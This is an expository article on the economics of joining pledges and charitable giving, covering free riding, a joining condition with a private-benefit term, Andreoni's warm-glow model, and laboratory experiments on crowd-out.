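# Warm glow, expressive benefits and commitment in the decision to join a pledge

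## The decision to join a pledge

A pledge is a stated promise to contribute to a shared goal or to act for it. People pledge part of their income to charity, promise to stop buying from a company, or put their names to a campaign. Most such goals need many people, and almost anyone who joins could have stayed out without changing the result. Economists and political scientists have long puzzled over why people join anyway. One answer they give is that joining carries a private benefit, apart from anything the pledge achieves. Their names for this benefit include warm glow, expressive benefit, duty, and the value of keeping one's word. These terms come from separate literatures, mostly on charitable giving and on voting, and they do not mean the same thing.

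Pledges differ in how tightly they bind signers, and some can be revoked. Giving What We Can's *The 10% Pledge*, which 10,926 people from 118 countries have taken, is a public commitment to give at least a tenth of one's income to highly effective charities. Giving What We Can leaves enforcement to the signer's conscience and accepts that resigning is sometimes the best course. The Giving Pledge, in which very rich people promise to give away at least half their wealth, also has no legal force. According to calculations by the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank, reported by Fortune (2025), eight of the 22 American signatories who have died met the promise in their lifetimes.

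A binding pledge has legal force. According to CharityJob's *About Founders Pledge*, entrepreneurs who join the charity Founders Pledge take on a legal obligation to donate a percentage of what they make when they sell their shares. A conditional pledge, or assurance contract, takes effect only if enough people sign. Founders Pledge instead treats the promise as void if the founder never makes money from the shares, however many other founders have joined.

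### The free-rider problem

The economist Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, gave the puzzle its modern form. Olson defined a collective good as one that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once any member has it. National defence is the usual example. Olson added that any common goal fits this definition, because reaching it benefits every member of the group, including those who did nothing.

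Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) uses the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imports of their crop. An organisation could lobby for the tariff if the farmers paid dues. But each farmer would get the higher price whether or not he had paid, and his dues alone would almost certainly not decide whether the tariff passed. So a farmer who cares only about his own income does not pay. If all the farmers reason this way, there is no lobby and no tariff, even though each would gladly have paid dues in exchange for the tariff.

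The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* defines a free rider as someone who receives a benefit without contributing towards the cost of producing it. Free riding is tempting because one more contribution will not make up the shortfall if others give too little, and the good will be produced anyway if they give enough.

Group size matters a great deal. David Hume observed in 1739–40 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each can see that the project will collapse if he doesn't do his part. He argued that a thousand neighbours cannot reach such an agreement, since each "seeks a pretext to free himself of the trouble and expence". Olson quantified the same idea by noting that in a group of ten identical members, each gets a tenth of the benefit his own effort produces, while in a group of a million each gets a millionth.

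Olson argued that the free-rider problem arises even when everyone in a group wants the same thing and agrees on how to get it. He also argued that states still have to tax, although they can appeal to patriotism, ideology and a common culture, and that no major state in modern history has funded itself through voluntary contributions.

### Nash equilibrium

Game theorists call this kind of standstill a Nash equilibrium. It is a set of choices, one for each person, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. Holt and Roth (2004) offer an "announcement test" in *The Nash equilibrium*. If all the players announced their choices at the same moment, nobody would want to reconsider.

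A standard laboratory game shows how an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. Four people have $10 each and may put any part of it into a common pool, and each then receives 50 cents for every dollar in the pool. A dollar put in brings its owner only 50 cents back, so each person always earns more by keeping it. All four end with $10 each if they keep their money and $20 each if they put everything in, but the second arrangement fails the announcement test because any one of them would want to take the money back. Many people contribute anyway. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022), a review of such experiments, lists this as an established regularity even when the players are anonymous and play only once.

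Suppose instead that a pledge succeeds only if at least 100 people in a population of 1,000 sign it. Signing costs $5, and success brings everybody $1,000, whether they signed or not. If nobody signs, one signature would achieve nothing, so "nobody signs" is an equilibrium. "Exactly 100 sign" is also an equilibrium, because any signer who left would make the pledge fail and lose $1,000, and a 101st signer would pay $5 for nothing. With 150 signers, any one of them could leave and save $5 without losing anything, so that is not an equilibrium. The good result is therefore stable once people reach it, unlike in the pool game. Reaching it is difficult because exactly 100 people must each believe that exactly 99 others will sign.

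### The condition for joining

Real signers cannot see what everyone else will do and have to guess. Four quantities describe the choice. Let c be the cost of joining, B the benefit to this person if the pledge succeeds, p the chance that this person's joining decides the result, and w a private benefit from joining that is the same whether or not the pledge succeeds. The person joins if

pB + w ≥ c.

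If B = 1,000, p = 0.001 and c = 5, the expected gain from influencing the result is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, which is 4 less than the cost. The person joins only if w is at least 4. When the cost is a share of income m, c is that share multiplied by m, so a 10% pledge has c = 0.1m.

Here p is the probability that the number of other joiners falls exactly one short of what the pledge needs. If a person thinks every number of signers among 999 others, from 0 to 999, is equally likely, p should be one in a thousand. A firmer belief can make p much higher or lower. If each of the 999 is as likely to sign as not, and the pledge needs 500 signatures, p is about 0.025 and pB is about 25, five times the cost, so no private benefit is needed to sign. If the same pledge needs only 100 signatures, it is practically certain to succeed without this person, so p is close to zero and w has to cover the whole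 cost of 5.

Some goods, such as clean air, have no threshold and improve a little with each contribution. For these goods, pB in the condition becomes the value to this person of the improvement they bring about, which in a large group is usually tiny as well.

The formula comes from the study of elections. Harder and Krosnick (2008) write the reward from voting as R = (B)(P) − C + D and credit the equation to Anthony Downs (1957). The term D, the satisfaction a person gains from voting, corresponds to w.

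### What can make up the shortfall

In the worked case, something has to be worth 4 to the person who signs. Olson's answer was the selective incentive, a reward or punishment given to individuals according to whether they have borne their share. Unions have offered members cheap group insurance, or made membership a condition of employment. Farm organisations in several countries have deducted dues from the rebates that farmers receive from cooperatives. A penalty on those who stay out has the same effect in the condition as a reward to those who join, so a fine of 4 on every non-signer would lead a person to sign just as a gift of 4 would. Olson required a selective incentive to be worth more than the person's whole share of the cost, which amounts to setting pB at zero. That is a reasonable approximation for a very large group but too strict for a medium-sized one.

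Olson counted social rewards as selective incentives too, because a group can ostracise one member and welcome another. He thought they worked mainly where people know one another face to face, and in large groups only when these are federations of small ones. In a footnote he allowed that guilt could also be a selective incentive, provided it troubled only those who had not contributed. But he did not use moral motives in his own explanations. He argued that nobody can prove why a given person acted, so an explanation that relies on conscience risks being untestable. He also had enough other explanations for the unions and lobbies he was studying, and most of these groups sought gains for their own members anyway.

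Two of the other explanations for signing require no private benefit. One is concern for other people. Olson argued that this would not help in a large group, because even a wholly unselfish person would not make a sacrifice with no perceptible effect, just as a sensible man would not fight a flood with a pail. That holds if the effect is negligible. But with a threshold, a signature has a small chance of producing a large gain, and a person who cares about others counts the gain to all of them. In the pledge with 1,000 beneficiaries, suppose the signer values a dollar to any other person at one cent to herself. B is then 1,000 for herself plus 999 × 10 for the rest, or 10,990, and with p = 0.001 the expected gain is about 11. She therefore signs at a cost of 5 even with w at zero.

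The other is error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that students regularly insist it is in a worker's interest to pay union dues voluntarily, and suggests that few people understand the logic of free riding. Someone who thinks p is 0.01 when it is 0.001 believes her expected gain is 10, so she joins.

So the fact that someone joined does not establish that w was positive. A more serious problem is that w can be set to whatever value makes the condition match the person's choice. Riker and Ordeshook faced this objection to the D term in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* (1968). In a retrospective with the same title (2006), Ordeshook recalled that once they had added D, critics could ask whether they had made voting rational only by turning rationality into a tautology. The objection is fair if w can be anything. It no longer applies if a theory specifies in advance what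 w responds to, because an experimenter can then change that thing and see whether people still join.

### Three questions to ask of a private benefit

A benefit belongs in w if a person receives it whether or not the pledge succeeds. The pleasure of having been on the winning side is private, but it does not belong in w because it depends on the pledge succeeding. It has to be multiplied by the probability of success, which can be far higher than p.

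The benefit a person gets from the act of signing may depend on how many others join without depending on whether the pledge succeeds. A person might enjoy signing more in company, or take more pride in being one of the first. The two kinds of dependence are easy to confuse because the number of signers also decides whether the pledge succeeds. One can separate them by asking whether the benefit would change if the number of signers changed without crossing the success threshold, say from 20 to 60 when the pledge needs 100.

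If a benefit of signing a pledge disappears when the signature is secret, it comes from having an audience; otherwise, it comes from the act of signing or from what the signer learns about herself by signing.

The table applies these questions to five benefits in their pure form. Warm glow is the private satisfaction people get from their own contribution. Expressive benefit comes from showing support for a side or a value, rather than from bringing it about. A kept word covers the value of having promised and the discomfort of breaking the promise. Image benefit comes from what joining leads people to believe about their own character, or others to believe about it. Social pressure is the discomfort of refusing a request made in person, which joining avoids.

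| Private benefit | Depends on success? | Depends on how many others join? | Depends on being seen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm glow | No | No | No |
| Expressive benefit | No | It can; some people like to cheer in a crowd | Not necessarily; a secret vote can express support |
| A kept word | Not directly | Only if the pledge is conditional | No |
| Image benefit | Usually not | Yes; a signature stands out more when few sign | Yes, except for self-image |
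| Social pressure | No | Sometimes; refusing is harder when one's friends have signed | Yes, by the person who asks |

Most people who join probably have several of these motives at once. In *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990), the source of the model behind the warm-glow row, the economist James Andreoni names social pressure, guilt and sympathy alongside warm glow as reasons to give. The evidence for the kept-word row is weaker than its short answers suggest. The nearest evidence in the review by Capraro and colleagues is about lying. In one set of experiments, people roll a die in private and are paid according to the number they report. The experimenter cannot tell whether any individual lied, but can compare the reports with what fair dice would produce. People are honest to a considerable degree, even though it lowers their pay. Reporting a die roll truthfully is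 different from keeping a promise, but the result suggests that a person's word can matter to them when nobody is watching.

In the same review, Capraro and colleagues classify warm glow as "outcome-based", because in Andreoni's model satisfaction depends on amounts of money, including the amount the giver gave. They use "outcome" to mean the whole list of who ends up with what. The joining condition uses the word more narrowly, to mean only whether the pledge reaches its goal. Warm glow is outcome-independent in this sense, because the donor has made the gift either way.

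## Warm glow: valuing one's own contribution

Economists added warm glow to their models of giving because a simpler model led to conclusions that hardly anyone could believe. In that model, a donor cares only about her own consumption and the total that a charity receives from everyone, including the government. Economists call such a donor a pure altruist. The idea goes back to Gary Becker's work in the 1970s on people who care about one another's welfare, and other economists worked out its implications for charities in the 1980s.

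### Pure altruism

Let x be a person's own consumption, g her gift, and E the sum of everyone else's gifts. The charity receives G = g + E in total. Her income m pays for her consumption and her gift, so x + g = m. A pure altruist has the utility function U(x, G), so she cares how much the charity gets but not whether the money comes from her.

Adding E to both sides of her budget gives x + G = m + E. Economists call the right-hand side, her own income plus everyone else's gifts, her social income. She is in effect dividing this sum between her own consumption and the charity's total, though she can't take back what others have given. If the government taxes her and gives the money to the charity, her income falls by the tax and E rises by the same amount, so her social income doesn't change. She still prefers the same division, and she gets back to it by cutting her own gift by exactly the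 amount of the tax.

Suppose m is 40, others give 10, and she puts equal weight on the logarithms of consumption and the total, so U = ln x + ln G. Her social income is 50, and she splits it equally between consumption and the charity's total, so the charity receives 25, of which she gives 15. If the government taxes her 6 and gives it to the charity, her income falls to 34 and others (counting the government) give 16. Her social income is still 50, so she gives 9 and the total stays at 25.

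This result, which economists call neutrality, doesn't depend on the logarithms. Warr (1982), in *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity*, found that donors cut their gifts by exactly a dollar for every dollar the government transfers, until private gifts reach zero. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, showed that moving a little wealth from some contributors to others leaves the total unchanged. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of that work, explain that the money has to move among people who already give, and that nobody can lose so much that she stops giving. If the tax in the example is 20, the donor can't cut her gift of 15 by that much, so she gives zero and the total rises to 30. If the 6 comes from people who never gave, they have no gifts to cut. The donor cuts hers only from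 15 to 12, and the total rises to 28.

Neutrality also holds across charities that share a donor. Suppose I give to a museum, you give to a homeless shelter, and a third person gives to both. If the government moves a dollar from me to you, I give the museum a dollar less, you give the shelter a dollar more, and the third person shifts a dollar from the shelter to the museum. Each charity receives as much as before, and each of us has as much left to spend on ourselves. Bernheim (1986), in *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods*, extended the neutrality results and concluded that the assumption behind them has "untenable implications".

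The model's predictions become less plausible in large groups. If n identical people each have an income of 40 and the preferences above, each gives 40/(n + 1). One person alone gives 20. Ninety-nine people give 40 cents each and raise 39.60 in total, and however many more join, the total never reaches 40. If the charity supported by those ninety-nine people receives a grant of 6 from abroad, its total rises by only 6 cents, because each of them gives 6 cents less.

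With these preferences, most people give nothing if incomes differ. A donor gives away whatever part of her income exceeds G, and anyone whose income is below G keeps all of it. If 990 people have an income of 40 and ten have an income of 100, the ten richest give about 9 each, the total, G, is about 91, and the other 990 give nothing. Andreoni's *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (1988) proves more generally that the fraction who contribute falls to zero as the population grows. But almost 70% of American households report giving to charity, according to Andreoni's *Charitable Giving* (2007), and Vesterlund's *Why Do People Give?* puts the figure for 2000 at 90%.

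### Impure altruism

Andreoni changed the utility function to U(x, G, g) in *Giving with Impure Altruism* (1989) and used the same form in his 1990 paper on warm-glow giving. The donor's gift g now counts twice, once as part of the total G and once because it is hers. Someone who puts no weight on g in its own right is a pure altruist, someone who puts no weight on G is a pure warm-glow giver, and someone who puts weight on both is an impure altruist.

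Neutrality fails because a tax of 6 passed on to the charity adds as much to G as a voluntary gift of 6 would, but adds nothing to g. If she cut her gift by the full 6, she would have the same consumption and the same total as before but less warm glow, so she cuts it by less.

The table repeats the example for three people who each have an income of 40 and differ only in what they care about. Others give 10 before the tax and 16 after it.

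| Giver | Utility | Own gift, before and after the tax | Total, before and after the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure altruist | ln x + ln G | 15, then 9 | 25, then 25 |
| Impure altruist | ln x + ½ ln G + ½ ln g | 18.0, then 14.4 | 28.0, then 30.4 |
| Pure warm-glow giver | ln x + ln g | 20, then 17 | 30, then 33 |

The warm-glow giver gives half her income whatever the charity receives, so she cuts her gift by 3 only because the tax has made her poorer. If the 6 had come from abroad, she would have kept giving 20 and the total would have risen to 36. A fall in giving after a tax therefore isn't proof of altruism. Measuring altruism requires separating the effect of the tax on the donor's income from the effect of the charity's extra money on her wish to give.

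The distribution of income also starts to affect total giving. If the pure altruist and the pure warm-glow giver in the table are a charity's only donors, the warm-glow giver gives 20, the altruist sees this and gives 10, and the charity has 30. If 6 of income is moved from the warm-glow giver to the altruist, their gifts become 17 and 14.5, and the charity has 31.5. In 1990, Andreoni derived the general rule that redistribution from less altruistic people to more altruistic ones raises the total.

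Other economists had proposed similar models before Andreoni. Cornes and Sandler's *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods* (1984) treated giving as joint production, in which a single gift yields both a public good and something private to the giver. Richard Steinberg combined the public and private motives in 1987. Kenneth Arrow had made the underlying point in 1974, writing that a person's welfare depends partly on what she herself has contributed to the welfare of others.

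### Why altruism fades in a large group

The last dollar that the impure altruist in the table gives is worth about 0.028 units of utility to her as part of her own gift and about 0.018 for what it adds to the total. In a group of 1,000 people exactly like her, each gives about 13.3 and the charity receives about 13,300. A dollar more or less then makes almost no difference to the value she puts on the total, but it is worth about as much to her as before as part of her own gift. The warm-glow part is now a thousand times the altruistic part, and with these preferences it is always n times as large in a group of n identical people. She still cares about the cause, but that concern now has almost no effect on how much she gives.

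Ribar and Wilhelm (2002), in *Altruistic and Joy-of-Giving Motivations in Charitable Behavior*, worked out when this happens in general. If each donor offsets a fraction of any outside grant, less of the grant survives as the number of donors grows. But more donors also mean a larger total, which makes each donor care less about adding to it or subtracting from it. With the utility functions economists normally use, the second effect is stronger, and in a very large group an outside grant displaces no private giving. In their illustration, where donors put nine times as much weight on the total as on their own gift, a tax-funded grant displaces private giving worth 70% of the grant with one donor, 37% with ten, 15% with fifty and 9% with a hundred.

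Andreoni's 2007 survey cites this work for the claim that warm glow "must dominate at the margin" in large economies. That is a little too strong, because Ribar and Wilhelm's result requires that the pleasure of giving a first dollar doesn't vanish as the total grows. They give a counterexample in which the donor treats her own gift and the charity's total as perfect substitutes. The pleasure of giving then wears off as others give more, individual gifts shrink towards zero, and any outside grant displaces private giving completely. People who feel that their own gift is negligible next to the total may be like this. Partial displacement in a very large group is possible in theory only if the two effects balance exactly.

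Altruists can also keep giving in a large group if the cause never becomes less urgent. One more mosquito net protects a child however many nets other donors have bought, and a donor might value every net equally. If her utility is ln x + G/36, she keeps 36 and gives away the rest, so with an income of 40 she gives 4, no matter what anyone else does. This looks like a 10% pledge, without any warm glow. But if her income rises to 50, she gives 14 rather than 10% of her income, which would be 5, because every further dollar goes to the charity. Few people treat a pay rise that way, although a signer of the 10% Pledge is free to regard the tenth as a minimum.

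Ribar and Wilhelm tested their theory on the accounts of 125 American relief and development charities from 1986 to 1992. They chose charities that work abroad because their donors are unlikely to use the services themselves. With the fullest set of controls, an extra dollar of government money was associated with a fall of about 13 cents in private gifts, and the margin of error ruled out a fall of more than 23 cents. Pure altruism in a large group implies a fall of a full dollar. The estimate could still be too low. A famine or a good grant-writer can bring in public and private money at the same time, which would hide any displacement, and Ribar and Wilhelm say they found no reliable way to exclude this. Donors may also not know what the government gives, though Ribar and Wilhelm calculated that donors would have to be very poorly informed for complete displacement to look like none.

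Abigail Payne's estimate is harder to reconcile with the theory, because it matches neither of the two outcomes that Ribar and Wilhelm expect in large groups. According to Andreoni's survey, Payne adjusted for the fact that the people who like a charity also elect the officials who fund it, and found that each dollar of grants displaced about 50 cents of donations. Charities, rather than donors, may be reacting to the grants. Andreoni and Payne found that charities cut fundraising after they receive a grant, and people who hear fewer appeals give less whatever their motives are.

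The theory at least offers an explanation for why the evidence differs so much between settings. Small laboratory groups show far more displacement than large charities do. Private relief also fell sharply in the 1930s, when the American government began to fund poor relief on a large scale. *A Positive Model of Private Charity and Public Transfers* (Roberts, 1984) interprets this decline as dollar-for-dollar displacement. Ribar and Wilhelm suggest that we should expect this when total relief starts out small, and that once it is large, further changes in public money hardly affect what donors do.

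When a pledge has many signers, as when a charity is large, one more contribution adds little to the donor's utility from the total. Suppose a person with an income of 40 is thinking of pledging a tenth, so that c = 4, and she cares about the total but gets no warm glow: U = ln x + ½ ln G. Giving up 4 lowers her utility by 0.105. If the charity would otherwise have 10, her 4 adds 0.168 through the larger total, so she signs. If 1,000 others have already signed for 4 each, the charity has 4,000 and her 4 adds only 0.0005. She would then sign only if a private benefit w made up more than 99% of the utility she loses. Unless the pledge has a success threshold that one signature might decide, a long list of signers is good evidence that most of them get something from signing itself, though they may also care about the cause.

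### What the term leaves open

Andreoni's model assumes that the giver values her own gift but doesn't explain why. Andreoni admitted in 2007 that the name "warm glow" is "slightly pejorative". He lists social pressure, guilt and sympathy as reasons, and Vesterlund adds several more. People may want to avoid scorn, as Becker suggested, or to give something back for their own good luck. Susan Rose-Ackerman proposed that some donors can't feel good about a charity until they have paid their fair share of it. Donors may also want a benefit of membership, such as concert tickets.

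All of these fit U(x, G, g) and make displacement incomplete, so researchers can't tell them apart by looking at how gifts respond to grants. The difference still matters for a pledge, because someone who signs out of guilt would rather nobody had asked her, while someone who enjoys signing is glad of the chance. Two campaigns could therefore collect the same number of signatures at the same cost, with one leaving its signers better off and the other leaving them worse off.

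Sympathy differs from the other motives on Andreoni's list. A person who feels for the recipients presumably wants them to be helped, which is a concern for G. Sympathy becomes a private benefit only if she would still be troubled after someone else had solved the problem, because only her own gift can relieve the feeling.

The model also measures warm glow by the size of the gift, which suits charity better than pledges. Part of the satisfaction of joining may be the same however much someone promises. If so, a 1% pledge gives nearly as much w as a 10% pledge at a tenth of the cost, and small pledges should attract many more people.

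### Moral satisfaction and the size of the good

If warm glow depends only on the amount given, it doesn't depend on what the money achieves. Ribar and Wilhelm point out that a donor who gives purely for the joy of giving would be indifferent to how much of her money the charity spends on administration. Arrow, by contrast, wrote that welfare comes partly "from the fact that the individual himself has contributed to that satisfaction", meaning someone else's satisfaction. On that view, a gift that helps ten people should please the giver more than one that helps a single person.

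In 1992, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch studied what people are willing to pay for public goods. Andreoni (1993) summarizes their finding in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, writing that willingness to pay rises with the "moral satisfaction" people get from giving, not just with the level of the good. If that satisfaction comes mainly from having supported a good cause, a project ten times the size will attract much less than ten times the money.

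A defender of pure altruism can reply that we should expect weak sensitivity to size when each addition to a good is worth less than the one before. Suppose a person has an income of 40 and the utility function ln x + 0.05 ln G, where x is her own consumption and G is the charity's total, with no warm glow term. If the charity has 10, she would pay up to 1.36 to have its total rise by 10 and up to 4.52 to have it rise by 100, which is about three times as much for an increase ten times as large.

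The reply that value diminishes works only when the project is large compared with what already exists. If the charity starts with 1,000, the same person would pay 0.02 for an extra 10 and 0.19 for an extra 100, nearly ten times as much. So if people offer about the same for a small project and one ten times its size, and both are tiny next to existing provision, diminishing value can't be the reason, and moral satisfaction is the better explanation. Most individual gifts to large causes are also tiny next to existing provision.

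People might expect more satisfaction from giving to a cause because they think it does more good. If so, a correlation between expected satisfaction and willingness to pay wouldn't show that people ignore results.

Warm glow can depend on how well a gift is spent without depending on the size of the problem. Charities behave as if donors care about results. Vesterlund notes that UNICEF told potential donors that $17 would immunise a child against six major diseases, and that Mercy Corps advertised that 94% of its support and revenue went to its programmes. These figures describe what a donor's own money does, so they would appeal equally to a pure altruist and to someone who wants the satisfaction of having personally immunised a child and gives no thought to how many children remain unimmunised.

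The size of w is therefore a poor guide to how much good a pledge will do, and a campaign for a minor cause may recruit as easily as one for a major cause. Giving What We Can partly avoids this problem by having signers promise to give to highly effective charities. A signer may get no more satisfaction from helping a hundred people than from helping one, but if she keeps her promise, her money will help more people.

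## Testing warm glow against concern for the outcome

Economists usually test for warm glow by moving money from a person's income to other people's gifts, keeping the total constant, and measuring the change in her own gift. Crowd-out is the fall in her gift as a share of the money moved. In the earlier example, where three donors each pay a tax of 6, crowd-out is 100% for the pure altruist, 60% for the impure altruist and 50% for the pure warm-glow giver.

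Crowd-out below 100% counts against pure altruism, but it doesn't measure how much altruism is left, because even a donor with no interest in the charity's total can show a crowd-out of 50%.

Researchers can't run this test cleanly on real charities, because they control neither the charities' fundraising nor what donors know about grants. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets both sums and tells the participants what they are.

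### Crowd-out in the laboratory

In 1993, Andreoni put students into groups of three and gave each of them seven tokens a round to invest in a common project. A payoff table showed what every combination would earn. The Nash equilibrium was three tokens each, which paid everyone 61 cents. Six tokens each would have paid everyone 109 cents, but a player whose two partners put in six could earn 210 cents by putting in nothing. Other groups played the same game with a tax, a rule that everyone had to invest at least two tokens. If the tax crowded out voluntary giving completely, a student who would have invested three tokens would now add only one to the compulsory two. Each condition had 36 students, who played 20 rounds and changed partners every four.

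The untaxed students invested 2.78 tokens on average and the taxed students 3.35, including the tax. The two-token tax raised investment by only 0.57 tokens, a crowd-out of 71.5%. In the last round with each set of partners, when nobody had future cooperation to protect, crowd-out rose to 84%.

Part of the 0.57 gap is mechanical, because the tax ruled out investing nothing or one token, which untaxed students did about 16% of the time. Counting each of those choices as two tokens would raise the untaxed average by about 0.25, nearly half of the gap. Andreoni recognised the problem and also compared how often students invested four or more tokens, which the tax left open to everyone. Taxed students did so 39% of the time and untaxed students 26%, so the minimum can't explain the whole gap.

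Another remaining possibility is that some students are happy to be generous but hate to be exploited. The tax guarantees them that both partners will put in at least two tokens. Andreoni credits this suggestion to the economist Vernon Smith and notes that it doesn't require warm glow.

Bolton and Katok (1998) also objected, in *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis*, that Andreoni's prediction assumes students care only about their own earnings. They could instead be pure altruists, each wanting to maximize whichever is smaller, her own earnings or her partners' average earnings. Three, four or five tokens each would then all be equilibria, with or without the tax, so taxed groups could settle on a higher number than untaxed groups without anyone feeling a warm glow.

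Bolton and Katok avoided this by using a dictator game, in which one person decides alone how to divide money with a stranger. Some students started with $18 and a partner who had $2, and others with $15 and a partner who had $5. A pure altruist who would give $8 in the first case should give $5 in the second, since both gifts leave each person with $10. Many students gave these amounts, but crowd-out across all students was 73.7%. The evidence that it fell short of 100% is thin. The p-value was 0.045, with 42 decisions in one condition and 73 in the other. It was 0.108 before Bolton and Katok added a second batch of students to the $15 condition.

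Their other finding is at least as hard to explain by pure altruism. An earlier experiment of theirs used the same sums and similar students, but described the task as a game between "Player A" and "Player B". When they called it a distribution task instead, students gave far more. Someone who cares only about how much each person ends up with should give the same amount under either description.

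Results varied widely in later experiments. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann (2004) repeated Andreoni's conditions and found almost complete crowd-out. Vesterlund and her co-authors cite another replication in which crowd-out was 96% or 67%, depending on the size of the tax. Gronberg, Luccasen and colleagues (2012), in *Are tax-financed contributions to a public good completely crowded-out?*, used a game in which a player's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do. They found 90% crowd-out, which was still low enough to reject pure altruism.

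*An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis* (Eckel, Grossman and Johnston, 2005) found both extremes of crowd-out in one experiment. Each participant picked a charity and then decided how much to give it. Participants started with $18 while the charity had $2, or with $15 while it had $5. Those who were told only these amounts showed essentially no crowd-out. Others read that they had started with $20 and that a tax had taken $2 or $5 of it for the charity. Their crowd-out was almost complete, although the sums were identical.

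Pure altruists would cut their gifts by the full amount of the tax under either description. Eckel and colleagues think warm glow fits better, because a person who knows that the tax came out of her own money can take credit for it and feels less need to give again. If they are right, complete crowd-out can come from people who care only about their own gift, and the usual assumption that a tax produces no warm glow is wrong for taxes that people notice.

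### Why one measurement can't identify the motive

Even without framing effects, a single crowd-out figure is compatible with very different motives. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give? Testing Pure and Impure Altruism*, demonstrate this with the utility function

U = (1 − α − β) ln x + α ln G + β ln g,

where α is the weight on altruism, β the weight on warm glow, and the rest goes to the donor's own consumption. They take a donor with an income of $40, when others give $10, and list four sets of weights that all produce a crowd-out of 80%. The table adds the gift that each set implies, and what crowd-out would be if others gave $60.

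| Weight on altruism (α) | Weight on warm glow (β) | Gift when others give $10 | Crowd-out when others give $10 | Crowd-out when others give $60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.01 | $4.70 | 80% | 3% |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | $16.40 | 80% | 35% |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | $26.70 | 80% | 67% |
| 0 | 0.80 | $32.00 | 80% | 80% |

The donor in the last row doesn't care about the charity's total at all, so a researcher who measured 80% and concluded that donors were mostly altruistic, with a little warm glow, could be completely wrong. The four donors give different amounts, and a researcher who was sure of the exact utility function could use those amounts to tell them apart. But a large gift might just mean that the function is slightly different from the one she assumed.

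Measuring crowd-out again when others give more separates the motives more reliably. A pure altruist's crowd-out stays at 100% as long as she is still giving, and a pure warm-glow giver's stays at 80%. Crowd-out falls only for donors with both motives, because their altruism counts for less as others give more.

Testing whether crowd-out falls as others give more is also a fairer test of impure altruism. Economists designed that model to explain incomplete crowd-out in the field, so finding it again in a laboratory adds little support. They did not design the model to predict that crowd-out would fall. This prediction needs some assumptions about the shape of the utility function, but without them the model makes almost no predictions that an experiment could refute.

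### Books for a child after a fire

To run this test, Vesterlund and colleagues needed a charity whose total funding they could control. They worked with the American Red Cross in southwestern Pennsylvania, which gives families shelter, clothing and a meal after house fires but had nothing specifically for the children. They paired each of 85 University of Pittsburgh students with a different child aged 1 to 12 whose home had burned. A foundation gave a fixed sum for books for that child, and the student could anonymously add to it. Each student knew that no one else would contribute to the child's books.

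Each student made six decisions, and the experimenters drew one at random to carry out. In two of them, she had $46 and the foundation gave $4, or she had $40 and it gave $10, for a total of $50 each time. In another two, she had $46 and the foundation gave $28, or she had $40 and it gave $34, for a total of $74. In the last two, she had $40 and the foundation gave $4 or $28. These let the experimenters measure how she responded to a change in her income alone and to a change in the foundation's gift alone.

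The students gave $20.82 on average, about half of what they had. Crowd-out was 94% when the foundation gave little and 77% when it gave more. These figures are slightly too low, because in an eighth of the decisions students gave everything or nothing, and someone already giving nothing can't cut her gift. After allowing for this, Vesterlund and colleagues estimated crowd-out at 97% and 82%. Only the 82% is statistically distinguishable from the 100% that pure altruism predicts, so an experimenter who had run only the first pair of decisions would have concluded that the students were pure altruists.

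The fall is less certain than either figure, with a p-value of 0.07, which many researchers would call suggestive. The decisions in which only the foundation's gift changed gave stronger evidence. An extra dollar from the foundation reduced the student's gift by about 64 cents when the foundation gave little and about 42 cents when it gave more (p = 0.013 for the difference). A student who gave purely for the warm glow wouldn't have reduced her gift at all.

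Vesterlund and colleagues then estimated the weights for the group as a whole. The weight was 0.594 on altruism and 0.021 on warm glow, which leaves 0.385 for the student's own consumption. Warm glow made up only 3.4% of the weight on giving. When they estimated weights for each student separately, they classed 43.5% as pure altruists, 38.8% as impure altruists and 9% as moved by warm glow alone. They couldn't classify the other seven students, nearly all of whom had given everything or nothing every time. Each student made only six decisions, so the estimates may have missed a small taste for warm glow in some of the pure altruists.

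The importance of a warm-glow weight of 0.021 depends on how much others give. According to these estimates, a student with $40 and no warm glow would stop giving once others had given $61.71, because another dollar's worth of books would no longer be worth a dollar to her. With the estimated warm glow, she would still give about $7 at that point. If others had given thousands, she would give about $2.10, or 5% of her money, almost entirely because of warm glow. Altruism therefore explains most of the students' giving in the experiment, where each student was the child's main source of books, but the same weights imply that warm glow would explain nearly all giving in a very large campaign.

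That calculation extrapolates the estimates far beyond the sums anyone tested, and the weights may differ for other causes. Vesterlund and colleagues expect their results to apply better to other humanitarian charities than to, say, gifts to one's old university.

### Gifts that change nothing

Crumpler and Grossman (2008), in *An experimental test of warm glow giving*, took the outcome out of the decision altogether. Each student at Saint Cloud State University chose one of ten charities, and the experimenter promised it $10. The student then received $10 of her own and could pass any part of it to the charity, but for every dollar she passed, the experimenter gave a dollar less. The charity got $10 whatever she did. (In one session, both sums were $15.)

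In the condition for joining, pB + w ≥ c, this design sets pB to zero, so anyone who gives $2 must get a private benefit worth at least $2 from giving. About 57% of the students gave something, and the average gift was about 20% of their money. In comparable experiments where gifts do reach the charity, people give between 30% and 50%, so Crumpler and Grossman conclude that warm glow accounts for a substantial part of ordinary giving.

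Confusion could produce the same result, since giving is the only mistake a student who misunderstands the rules can make. After the experiment, 28% of the students couldn't say how much a charity would receive if they passed it $5. Crumpler and Grossman left these students out of the 57%. In later sessions they added a short quiz before the decision, and the share of givers among students who understood the rules fell from 77% to 51%. The quiz evidently corrected some misunderstandings that the question after the experiment failed to detect. It may also have led some students to think that giving was pointless.

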